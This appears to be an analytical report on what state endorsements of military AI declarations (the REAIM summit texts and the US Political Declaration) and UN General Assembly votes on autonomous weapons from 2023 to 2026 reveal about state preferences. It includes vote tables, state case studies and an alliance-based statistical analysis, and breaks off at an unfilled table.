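# What State Endorsements of Non-Binding Military AI Declarations Reveal About State Preferences

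## Military AI declarations and how states join them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, manage supplies, advise commanders and guide weapons. Since 2023, governments have drafted several international texts on military AI and invited other governments to support them. The texts come from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM); the United States, which launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy; and the UN General Assembly, which has passed yearly resolutions. None is legally binding, but most governments have taken a public position on at least one. The lists of supporters and vote counts are the broadest public record of where states stand on military AI.

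Military AI covers far more than weapons. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) include payroll, recruitment and the analysis of surveillance data. Steene is a Pentagon official who worked on the US text. A typical case is a decision-support system that combines drone video with intercepted signals and gives a list of possible targets to an officer, who still makes the decision.

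An autonomous weapon, which UN texts call a "lethal autonomous weapons system", selects and attacks targets without further human action. Under the definition in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024), sensor data must trigger the force, with no human input. A drone meets this definition if, after launch, it circles over a battlefield, matches its camera images against stored pictures of tanks and dives at the first match with nobody approving the strike. A drone that a pilot steers onto a tank by video link is not autonomous. Press reports blur this distinction. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) writes of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", spreading in wars from Ukraine to Iran, though people still pilot many of those drones.

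Diplomats have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe a long argument over whether the definition should include the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want to count only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to keep guided missiles outside any new rules. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the UK answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could make the definition too narrow. Bruun and colleagues attribute such disputes to states' interests in how many weapons a future instrument would cover.

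### The responsible-use declarations

The three REAIM outcome documents and the Political Declaration are responsible-use declarations: they set out principles for using military AI and ban no system.

Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first REAIM summit to a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. When it invited proposals for the summit, however, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) left autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora" and turned to the wider military uses of AI.

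The Netherlands held the summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The outcome document, the REAIM (2023) Call to Action, has 25 short paragraphs and is open to support from states, companies and universities. Supporters recognise that military AI has both benefits and risks, and that adopting it too slowly may put a state at a military disadvantage. They pledge to work to keep humans accountable for decisions, and invite states to write national strategies and exchange good practice. The text does not mention autonomous weapons or nuclear weapons.

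South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in September 2024, alongside the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action is more specific. It lists applications that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons and combat decision-support systems, and its supporters stress the need to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. RSIS (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, identifies that clause and those on legal reviews and data governance as potentially the most important for later norms. Another paragraph protects military research by stating that work on responsible AI can proceed in parallel and should not hamper innovation, so a state with an AI weapons programme could join without changing that programme.

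Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026. Its outcome document, the REAIM Pathways to Action, turns the earlier principles into steps a defence ministry could take. It asks states to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, consider risk assessments before deployment, keep audit trails that include incident reports, and name a responsible official, such as a chief responsible AI officer. It also proposes voluntary confidence-building measures between states, such as considering crisis-communication arrangements and, where national security allows, sharing information on national policies. The document introduces all of these measures with the words "we invite", and it omits the Seoul clause on nuclear weapons.

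The United States launched its own text during the Hague summit in 2023 and announced the first group of endorsers that November. Only states can endorse it. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures, lettered A to J:

- A: armed forces should adopt and implement the principles.
- B: states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law.
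- C: senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications.
- D: states should minimise unintended bias.
- E: personnel should exercise appropriate care.
- F: a state's own defence staff should be able to audit how developers built a system.
- G: users should have enough training to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking.
- H: each system should have explicit, well-defined uses.
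- I: testing should continue across the system's whole life.
- J: safeguards should allow people to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

Endorsing states also promise to implement the measures, to publish "appropriate information" about how they do so and to keep talking to one another. These promises go further than anything in the REAIM texts, but outsiders cannot check them because, as Steene and Jenks explain, measure F gives no access to anyone beyond a state's own defence establishment. Steene and Jenks also trace several measures to existing US policy. Pentagon rules already required senior review of most autonomous weapons, and the measure on bias follows a Pentagon principle and closely resembles a NATO one. Part of the Declaration therefore restated commitments that the United States and its NATO allies had already made. The Declaration contains no ban and no measure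 on nuclear weapons.

### The UN resolutions

A state or group of states, called the sponsor, drafts a UN resolution on these subjects and seeks support for it. The draft goes to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, which votes on it and, if it adopts the draft, recommends it to the full Assembly. The Assembly then holds its own vote, usually in December. Two series of these resolutions are relevant here.

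Austria leads the sponsors of the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. The first, resolution 78/241 of December 2023, affirmed that international law applies to such weapons and voiced concern about their effect on global security, according to CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It also led to a Secretary-General's report on the subject. Resolution 79/62 of 2024 set up two days of consultations in New York, held in May 2025, which Bruun and colleagues describe as the first mandated meeting on autonomous weapons at UN headquarters. Resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), called on the states in the Geneva weapons talks to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Its preamble notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument, meaning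 a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, but the Assembly did not itself call for one. None of the three resolutions bans a weapon or opens treaty negotiations.

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, sponsor the UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. The first, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), resolution 79/239, affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, encouraged states to hold exchanges, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a specific focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. Its successor, resolution 80/58 of 2025, created three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Introducing that text in the First Committee, the Dutch delegate said the sponsors did not presume "a fixed endpoint",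 according to the UN transcript. A government can therefore vote yes without agreeing that the talks should lead to any rules.

### What a state does when it joins

States join the responsible-use declarations by endorsing them, which means publicly stating that they support the text. Endorsement is one of several acts open to states, and these acts place very different burdens on them.

| Act | Cost to the state | What it commits the state to |
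|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a declaration | An announcement; embarrassment later if practice differs | Nothing in law; for the Political Declaration, a political promise to implement it |
| Co-sponsoring a resolution | Public association with the text before the vote | Nothing in law |
| Voting yes | A position on the record | Nothing in law |
| Voting no | Visible isolation when few others do the same | Nothing |
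| Abstaining | Some exposure, less than a no | Nothing |
| Not voting | Very little | Nothing |
| Signing a treaty | Scrutiny at home and from allies | A duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratification |
| Ratifying a treaty | Usually parliamentary approval, and changes to law, training or weapons | Every duty in the treaty |

States can attend a summit without endorsing its document. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the result, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. States can also endorse a document after the summit ends, so a count of endorsers needs a date. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), Hoekstra, the Dutch foreign minister, said in The Hague that more than 60 countries had endorsed the Call to Action and that he hoped more would follow.

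UN votes show state preferences in finer detail. Before a vote in the First Committee, the secretary reads out the new co-sponsors and invites others to add their names. At a member's request, the chair can then hold a separate vote on a single paragraph, so a government can reject that paragraph and still accept the whole text. Some texts pass without a vote, but 49 of the committee's 63 drafts and decisions in the 2025 session went to recorded votes, according to a United Nations summary. Delegations may also explain their positions, and these speeches often carry more information than the votes they accompany. For example, the verbatim record of the UN First Committee (2023) includes one delegate's objection that the draft on autonomous weapons focused "one-sidedly and unjustifiably" on risks.

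Not voting is the hardest act to interpret. The voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists 26 non-voting members separately from the 11 that abstained. An abstaining delegate was present and declined to take a side, whereas a non-voting state may have had nobody present, lost its vote over unpaid dues, or stayed away on purpose.

### Why one state can block the Geneva talks

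The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, has been the main forum on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. A group of governmental experts has led the work in Geneva since 2017. Its mandate for 2024–26 was to formulate, "by consensus", elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether that instrument would be binding. Consensus here means that the group adopts a text without a vote if no participating state formally objects. If a single state objects to the text the chair proposes, the meeting ends without a result.

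Supporters of a strong text therefore have to weaken it until the most reluctant state stops objecting. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down outcome of the November 2026 review conference to opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Yet nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

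By blocking a new CCW protocol, a state can prevent a standard that would carry the forum's authority and that others would use to judge its conduct. It does not need to block the protocol to avoid a legal duty, since the protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough to adopt a resolution, but the resolutions examined here are recommendations. States could also negotiate a treaty through the Assembly or outside the UN, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the states that had objected in the CCW would probably not join.

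Consensus decision-making also makes support for a treaty weaker evidence of a state's preferences. A government can call strongly for a treaty if it expects Washington or Moscow to block it, because it doesn't expect to have to sign one soon.

### Preferences and the acts that reveal them

In this report, a state's preference means what it would choose if the choice had consequences, such as having to scrap a weapon it had already paid for. Nobody can observe this directly, because governments keep their deliberations secret, foreign and defence ministries often want different things, and diplomats choose their words for an audience. Observers have to infer preferences from what governments do.

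It is easy to infer too much about a state's preferences from its vote. When 166 states voted for resolution 79/62, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) said the record total highlighted an urgent need to negotiate a ban. But those states had voted for two days of consultations, which a government opposed to any ban could sincerely support. The United States voted yes that year and no the next. Bruun and colleagues list a change of administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to the wording among the likely causes, and the vote alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

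Observers can learn more about a state's preferences from acts that take some work, such as submitting written views. The Secretary-General received written views on autonomous weapons from 73 states in 2024, but when he asked about other military uses of AI a year later, only 31 member states replied. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to address them. Many governments that voted for the military AI resolutions may hardly have formed a preference yet.

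Explanations differ on how much endorsements and votes since 2023 reveal about what states would accept if the rules were binding. One is that governments follow their allies, so endorsing the US-led declaration mainly reflects closeness to Washington. Another is that positions depend on military capability, so states that build AI-enabled weapons, or expect to, support texts that do not restrict those weapons, while states without them favour limits. A third is regime type, with democracies that have a record of humanitarian commitments joining and autocracies staying away. Sceptics reply that endorsements and votes reveal little about what any government wants, because governments give up nothing by making them.

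## Which states endorsed and how states voted, 2023–2026

Far more states vote for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI than endorse the responsible-use declarations. At least 152 states have voted for a text on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, whereas the best-supported summit documents had about 60 endorsers when their meetings closed. Only 13 to 18 states have voted no or abstained on autonomous weapons each time, but they have included China, Israel, Russia and Türkiye.

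### Endorsements of the declarations

Each count in the table carries a date, because some governments joined late.

| Text | When counted | Endorsing states |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action (The Hague) | February 2023, close of summit | More than 60 |
| Political Declaration | November 2023, first announcement | About 31 |
| Political Declaration | November 2023, after further endorsements | 46, including the United States |
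| REAIM Blueprint for Action (Seoul) | September 2024, close of summit | 61, with 96 states represented |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (A Coruña) | February 2026, close of summit | 35, with 85 states attending |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (A Coruña) | 2026, Spain's later list | 45 |

The Hague and Seoul summits drew nearly the same number of endorsements. Hoekstra announced more than 60 endorsers in 2023, and *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) gives 61 for the Blueprint. In Seoul, 64 per cent of the states represented endorsed the outcome.

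In A Coruña, only 41 per cent of the attending states had endorsed the declaration by the close. Ten more joined later, bringing the total to 45, still 16 below Seoul's 61. The gap is probably wider, because Seoul's total does not include later endorsements. The United States signed the Call to Action in 2023 but is not on the 2026 list.

The names on that list, which Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) gives in full, are these:

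- European Union members (22): Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden.
- Other European states and their neighbours (9): Albania, Armenia, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
- Asia and the Pacific (6): Australia, Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
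- Africa (4): Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal.
- The Americas (4): Canada, Chile, Ecuador and Panama.

The list includes every government that hosted or co-hosted one of the three summits. France and the United Kingdom are the only permanent members of the UN Security Council on it. Five EU members, all on the Union's eastern side, are absent: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa are also absent, so the list lacks most of the larger countries of the global South.

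The United States instead spent nine months gathering support for the Political Declaration before it announced the first 31 or so endorsers at the start of November 2023. The total reached 46 later that month.

Reuters has published contradictory accounts of China's record on the summit texts. It reported from The Hague in 2023 that China had endorsed the Call to Action, but its coverage of the 2026 A Coruña summit said China had stayed out of both earlier documents. The 2023 report is the better evidence because a journalist wrote it as governments were signing, while the 2026 story looked back over three years. AFP's report from Seoul confirms that China attended the 2024 summit but did not sign. China therefore endorsed the first text, which was the shortest and vaguest of the three, declined the second, and does not appear on Spain's list for the third.

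Of the three texts, only Seoul's contained a clause on human control over nuclear weapons. That clause might explain why China refused to endorse the Seoul text in 2024, but not why it also didn't endorse the 2026 text, which had no such clause.

### Votes at the United Nations

Vote totals for the same resolution differ between the First Committee and the full Assembly because some delegations vote in only one of them.

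For 2023, the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists every state that voted no or abstained in committee. For 2024, the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* lists the three states that voted no in the Assembly but gives only the total number of abstentions. For 2025, the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives the full committee roll calls, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the dissenters in the Assembly that December.

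| Resolution and vote | Yes–no–abstain | Did not vote | Voted no | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons 78/241, committee, 1 November 2023 | 164–5–8 | 16 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Autonomous weapons 78/241, Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | 26 | 4 states | 11 states |
| Autonomous weapons 79/62, committee, 5 November 2024 | 161–3–13 | 16 | 3 states | 13 states |
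| Autonomous weapons 79/62, Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | 9 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 states |
| Autonomous weapons 80/57, committee, 6 November 2025 | 156–5–8 | 24 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| Autonomous weapons 80/57, Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | 16 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
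| Military AI 80/58, committee, 2025 | 163–5–5 | 20 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| Military AI 80/58, Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 167–5–5 | 16 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

The column for states that did not vote counts the rest of the UN's 193 members. The 2024 committee totals come from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), a news page by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that wants a treaty. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* gives the same figures. In the 2026 session, the committee backed a fourth text on autonomous weapons with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is seven more than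 in committee a year earlier. The full Assembly normally holds its own vote in December.

SGI's *Adoption of UN Resolution Marks a Historic Milestone Toward New International Law* (2024), a statement by the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International, gives two figures for the yes votes in December 2023, first 152 and then 141 out of 156. The figure of 152 fits the General Assembly's record, in which 152 yes votes, four noes, 11 abstentions and 26 non-voting members add up to 193. The figure of 141 looks like an arithmetic slip. Someone seems to have added the 152 yes votes and the four noes to get 156, then subtracted the noes and the 11 abstentions.

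#### Turnout and the size of the majority

In the Assembly, yes votes on autonomous weapons rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, then fell to 164 in 2025. In committee, they fell from 164 to 161 to 156. Most of this movement reflects turnout. The 2023 Assembly vote took place three days before Christmas, and 26 members cast no vote, compared with nine in 2024. Human Rights Watch hailed the 166 yes votes of 2024 as a record, but that year also had the most states taking part and the most taking part without voting yes (18, up from 15 in 2023). As a share of the states taking part, yes votes slipped from 91 per cent in 2023 to 90 per cent in 2024, then rose to 93 per cent in 2025.

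A count of yes votes therefore overstates how much opinion has moved in either direction. The fall in committee from 161 yes votes in 2024 to 156 in 2025 is not clear evidence of weakening support, because the number of states voting no or abstaining also fell, from 16 to 13, and eight fewer states took part overall.

Majorities like these are common on disarmament questions. On the day it adopted the two AI texts in 2025, the Assembly voted 177 to 2 for a resolution against an arms race in outer space, and 159 to 1, with 19 abstentions, for one promoting the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Support is much lower when a text is tied to something that powerful states and their allies reject outright, such as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The resolution supporting that treaty passed the same day by 119 to 45.

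#### Which states changed sides

A core group of states withheld support in committee in both 2023 and 2025, while the rest of the group changed. Belarus and Russia voted no both times, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained both times. Israel and North Korea went from abstaining to voting no. India, Mali and Niger went from no to yes, and the United Arab Emirates went from abstaining to yes. Syria abstained in 2023 and did not vote in 2025.

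Five states voted no or abstained in 2025 after doing neither in 2023: Argentina, Burundi, Nicaragua, Poland and the United States, which had backed the first two resolutions. Burundi abstained in committee on 6 November 2025 and voted no in the Assembly less than four weeks later. No other state that voted no or abstained at either stage in 2025 changed its vote between the two.

The number of co-sponsors joining Austria on the autonomous weapons resolution fell from 42 in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch, to 30 in 2025. The 2025 count includes the State of Palestine, an observer without a vote. Ten states, including Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and Switzerland, were main sponsors alongside Austria that year. Three of the 30 co-sponsors, Cabo Verde, Tonga and Venezuela, did not vote on the text in committee. Since they had sponsored it, their absence cannot have been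 opposition, so not voting is not reliable evidence that a state opposes the text.

States divided in almost the same way on the two 2025 resolutions, the first on autonomous weapons and the second on other military uses of AI. Ten states voted no or abstained on military AI in the Assembly, and all ten also did so on autonomous weapons. Only China, Poland and Türkiye voted yes on military AI but abstained on autonomous weapons. Belarus, one of the ten, abstained on military AI and voted no on autonomous weapons.

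#### Votes on single paragraphs

Votes on individual paragraphs show reservations that a state's yes vote on the whole text does not. The First Committee held 11 such votes on the autonomous weapons text in 2023 and 11 more in 2025, and the General Assembly held 19 in December 2024.

In 2023, the paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons passed 148 to 1, with India opposed. India also cast the only vote against the paragraph expressing concern about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. Belarus, India, Mali, North Korea and Russia voted against a reference to a Human Rights Council resolution on new military technology, and eight states abstained. Iran, which abstained, said the text did not need to mention human rights. It also objected that the draft left the weapons undefined and that it cited an event that had excluded some states.

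By 2025 the reservations had spread to states that voted yes overall. A resolution has preambular paragraphs, which give its background and reasons, and operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly decides or asks for. Eight of the 156 states that voted for resolution 80/57 in committee abstained on at least one paragraph:

| State | Paragraphs on which it abstained |
|---|---|
| India | Preambular 2; operative 1 and 3 |
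| Japan | Preambular 10; operative 3 |
| Latvia | Preambular 10 and 12; operative 3 |
| Lithuania | Preambular 1, 10 and 12; operative 3 |
| Nepal | Operative 3 |
| Paraguay | Preambular 10 and 12; operative 3 and 4 |
| Romania | Preambular 10 and 12; operative 3 |
| South Korea | Preambular 10; operative 3 |

Operative paragraph 3 drew the most resistance, with 135 votes in favour, five against and 13 abstentions. All eight of these states abstained.

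States that cast different final votes can vote almost identically on individual paragraphs. Lithuania and Poland each abstained on four of the 11 paragraphs, three of them the same, and supported the other seven. Lithuania then voted for the resolution as a whole, and Poland abstained. Sorting states into supporters and doubters by the final vote would put these two neighbours in different camps on very little evidence.

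### Six states across the texts

China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and Türkiye all have substantial armed forces, and their records differ more than a list of dissenters suggests.

| State | Autonomous weapons, committee 2023 | Autonomous weapons, committee 2025 | Military AI, committee 2025 | REAIM Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Not on the list |
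| India | No | Yes | Yes | Not on the list |
| Israel | Abstained | No | No | Not on the list |
| Pakistan | Not among the noes or abstentions | Yes | Yes | Endorsed |
| Russia | No | No | No | Not on the list |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Endorsed |

Russia has been the most consistent. It told the First Committee in 2023 that the Geneva expert group was the only proper forum for discussing autonomous weapons and that moving the discussion elsewhere would split the talks. It also argued that these weapons could outperform a human operator and reduce errors, and that existing law already covered them. It opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. Its later votes fit that position. In the 2025 committee session, Russia voted against five paragraphs of the autonomous weapons text, abstained on the other six and voted against the text as a whole. It also voted against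 the military AI resolution, which proposed only informal exchanges.

The UN catalogue entry for General Assembly resolution 80/57 almost certainly lists the wrong additional sponsors. It names Russia, China, Colombia, Eritrea, Guatemala, Guyana, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, Nicaragua, the Philippines and Venezuela. Russia voted against the resolution both in committee and in the full Assembly, and China and Nicaragua abstained both times. Five of the other listed states, including Mexico and the Philippines, had already sponsored it in committee and did not need to join again. The names also come from the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting, but the vote took place at the 52nd. Most likely, a cataloguer attached another resolution's sponsors to this one.

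China never voted against either series of resolutions in the roll calls that name the dissenters. On autonomous weapons it abstained in 2023 and 2025, and in 2025 it also abstained on each of the 11 paragraphs. On military AI it voted yes, and in committee it supported all seven operative paragraphs put to a separate vote. China votes for the UN text that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor, but it has not endorsed the last two summit documents. Since the UN resolution covers much the same subject, something about the summits themselves may explain the difference.

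Türkiye voted the same way as China on the autonomous weapons text in 2025, abstaining on each paragraph and on the whole. It also voted yes on the military AI resolution and each of its operative paragraphs. The two governments differed only at the summits, where Türkiye endorsed the Pathways to Action and China did not.

India has moved furthest. In 2023 it opposed the autonomous weapons resolution, and Human Rights Watch listed it among the states that did not support the text in the Assembly that December while investing heavily in such systems. It was not among the three states that voted no in the Assembly in 2024, and in 2025 it voted yes, though it abstained on three paragraphs. It also voted for the military AI resolution, abstaining on its first operative paragraph. India still did not endorse the A Coruña declaration.

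Israel moved from abstaining in 2023 to voting against both the autonomous weapons and military AI resolutions in 2025. In votes on individual paragraphs, however, it supported the first preambular paragraph of the autonomous weapons text, on which China and Türkiye abstained, and one operative paragraph of the military AI text. It mostly abstained on the other paragraphs of the autonomous weapons text and voted against two.

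Pakistan is the only one of the six to have supported all three texts from 2025 and 2026. It voted for the military AI resolution, and for the autonomous weapons resolution and each of its 11 paragraphs. It later endorsed the Pathways to Action. India's and Pakistan's votes on the two UN texts have converged, but the two countries still differ on the summit text.

### How far endorsers and voters overlap

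All 45 states on Spain's list of endorsers of the summit text had voted for the UN resolution on military AI in committee three months earlier. Another 118 states voted for the resolution but are not on the list, including Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Poland and South Africa. Their absence from the list reveals little about their positions, since many may not have attended the summit and some may have seen no reason to add their names.

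The overlap is nearly as complete on autonomous weapons. In the 2025 committee vote, 43 of the 45 endorsers voted yes, Türkiye abstained, and Ukraine did not vote. Ukraine did vote for the military AI resolution in the same session.

Of the 31 sponsors of the 2025 UN text on autonomous weapons, counting Austria and Palestine, only eight endorsed the Pathways to Action principles for responsible use: Armenia, Austria, Belgium, Ecuador, Ireland, Malta, the Philippines and Switzerland. Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico, New Zealand, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka, all main sponsors, did not.

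The UN General Assembly was more divided in a separate vote in December 2025 on a new text about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The text demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" until states have eliminated those weapons. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. Six of the nine had voted no or abstained on both AI resolutions. The Central African Republic had not voted on either in committee, while France and the United Kingdom had voted for both.

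Both also endorsed the Pathways to Action, and the United Kingdom had co-hosted the Seoul summit, whose document stressed human control over nuclear decisions. Their votes do not necessarily mean that they reject human control, because the resolution tied its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states may dislike that link for reasons unrelated to AI.

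## The view that endorsement follows alliances

France and the United Kingdom voted against the 2025 UN text on AI in nuclear command. Yet *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp 2024) notes that both had already joined the United States in a statement promising human control over nuclear decisions, so something other than the text's subject probably decided their votes. Supporters of the alliance view apply the same reasoning to the responsible-use declarations, arguing that a government endorses them mainly to show whom it stands with and that its opinion of military AI matters less.

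Governments have practical reasons to follow their allies. Many have no developed policy on military AI, so following an ally that has one saves work. Refusing a request from the United States also takes more explaining than agreeing to it. Allied forces also operate together. Depp advises the United States to seek endorsements from countries where it hopes to base autonomous systems, such as the Philippines, because a partner that considers the systems unsafe may object to working with them. An endorsement obtained that way partly reflects the military partnership.

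Organisers also influence the list of endorsers by choosing whom to invite. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in an earlier yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that Russia received no invitation to the Seoul summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, so its absence from the list is not evidence of its opinion of the text.

Some observers in China also see alliances behind these texts. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites an analyst named Jin, who argues that Washington prefers "small-circle" rules within its alliance system. If officials in Beijing agree, that would help explain why China votes for the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI at the UN, where every member has a vote, but has declined the last two summit texts. Jin, however, attributes China's refusal in A Coruña to doubts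 about vague phrases such as "responsible use".

### Measuring alignment from UN votes

Testing the alliance view requires a measure of how close each state is to Washington. Political scientists often use ideal points, which are positions on a scale inferred from UN votes. In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) estimated ideal points for 1946 to 2012 on a single scale, which they interpret as a state's position toward the US-led liberal order.

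If every vote is either yes or no, the model is:

Pr(state i votes yes on item j) = F(β_j·θ_i − α_j)

- θ_i (theta) is the ideal point of state i.
- β_j (beta) measures how strongly item j separates states along the scale. When it is positive, states with a high θ are more likely to vote yes. When it is negative, they are less likely to. Near zero, a state's position hardly affects its vote.
- α_j (alpha) measures how hard item j is to support. A popular text has a strongly negative α, so even states far apart on the scale vote for it.
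- F is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A common choice is the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The table applies this formula to two invented states and three invented texts.

| Text | β | α | Chance of yes, state near Washington (θ = 1.5) | Chance of yes, state far from Washington (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive, and close to Washington's position | 2 | 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
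| Popular almost everywhere | 0.2 | −3 | 96% | 94% |
| Divisive, and far from Washington's position | −2 | 0 | 5% | 88% |

Researchers can't observe θ, β or α directly, so they estimate the values that best fit the whole record of votes. States that vote alike on many divisive items get similar values of θ. Bailey and colleagues use an ordinal model, which treats an abstention as an answer between yes and no. Their model is also dynamic, so a state's θ can change over time. They use the content of the UN's agenda to keep the scale comparable across periods.

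The scale has no natural direction, so researchers choose one, usually with the United States at the high end. They measure a state's alignment with the United States by the distance between the two countries' θ values. That distance can grow because either country has moved.

If the alliance view is right, states close to the United States on this scale should be the most likely to endorse a US-backed declaration. A fair test would estimate θ without the votes on AI, so that the same votes do not help produce both the measure and the result. The UN votes on military AI would add little anyway, because almost every participating state voted yes, as with the popular text in the table. The endorsement lists distinguish between states more clearly, since fewer than a quarter of UN members are on Spain's list.

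Ideal points are a limited measure of alliance. Bailey and Voeten (2018) point out in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* that earlier dynamic models had only one dimension. A single number cannot show when a state agrees with Washington on most questions but disagrees on disarmament. Austria, for example, endorsed the US-led declaration but leads the autonomous weapons resolutions, which Washington opposed in 2025.

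Voting blocs expose a second limit of the simple model, which treats votes as independent once it accounts for each state's position. EU members, for example, often agree on a common line beforehand. Gallop and Minhas, in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, criticise ideal points for missing such effects, where a state's vote depends on its ties with several others at once.

### NATO members and the endorsement lists

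NATO membership is a cruder measure than θ, but it is easy to check. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 endorsers, including 24 of the 32 NATO members (75 per cent) and 21 of the 161 other UN members (13 per cent).

An odds ratio is the usual summary of such a gap. Among NATO members, 24 endorsed and eight did not, for odds of 3. Among other states, 21 endorsed and 140 did not, for odds of 0.15. Dividing 3 by 0.15 gives an odds ratio of 20. The share of NATO members that endorsed was a little under six times the share of other states that did, so the odds ratio does not mean that NATO members were 20 times as likely to endorse.

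The ratio exaggerates how much more willing NATO members were to endorse, because many non-members did not attend the A Coruña summit. Spain counted 85 states there. If all 45 endorsers and all 32 NATO members attended, then 21 of the 53 other states present endorsed, and the odds ratio among attending states is about 4.6. It would be higher if some of the eight NATO members that did not endorse were absent. Alliance membership therefore still predicts endorsement among attending states, but much of the original gap may come from differences in attendance.

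The pattern is stronger for the US-sponsored *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The State Department's November 2023 list of endorsers includes 44 UN members besides the United States, as well as Kosovo, which is not a UN member. The next table excludes the United States from both rows, which raises the ratio for Spain's list from 20 to 23. It counts Sweden as a NATO member, although Sweden joined only in 2024.

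| Text | Lead government | NATO members endorsing | Other UN members endorsing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
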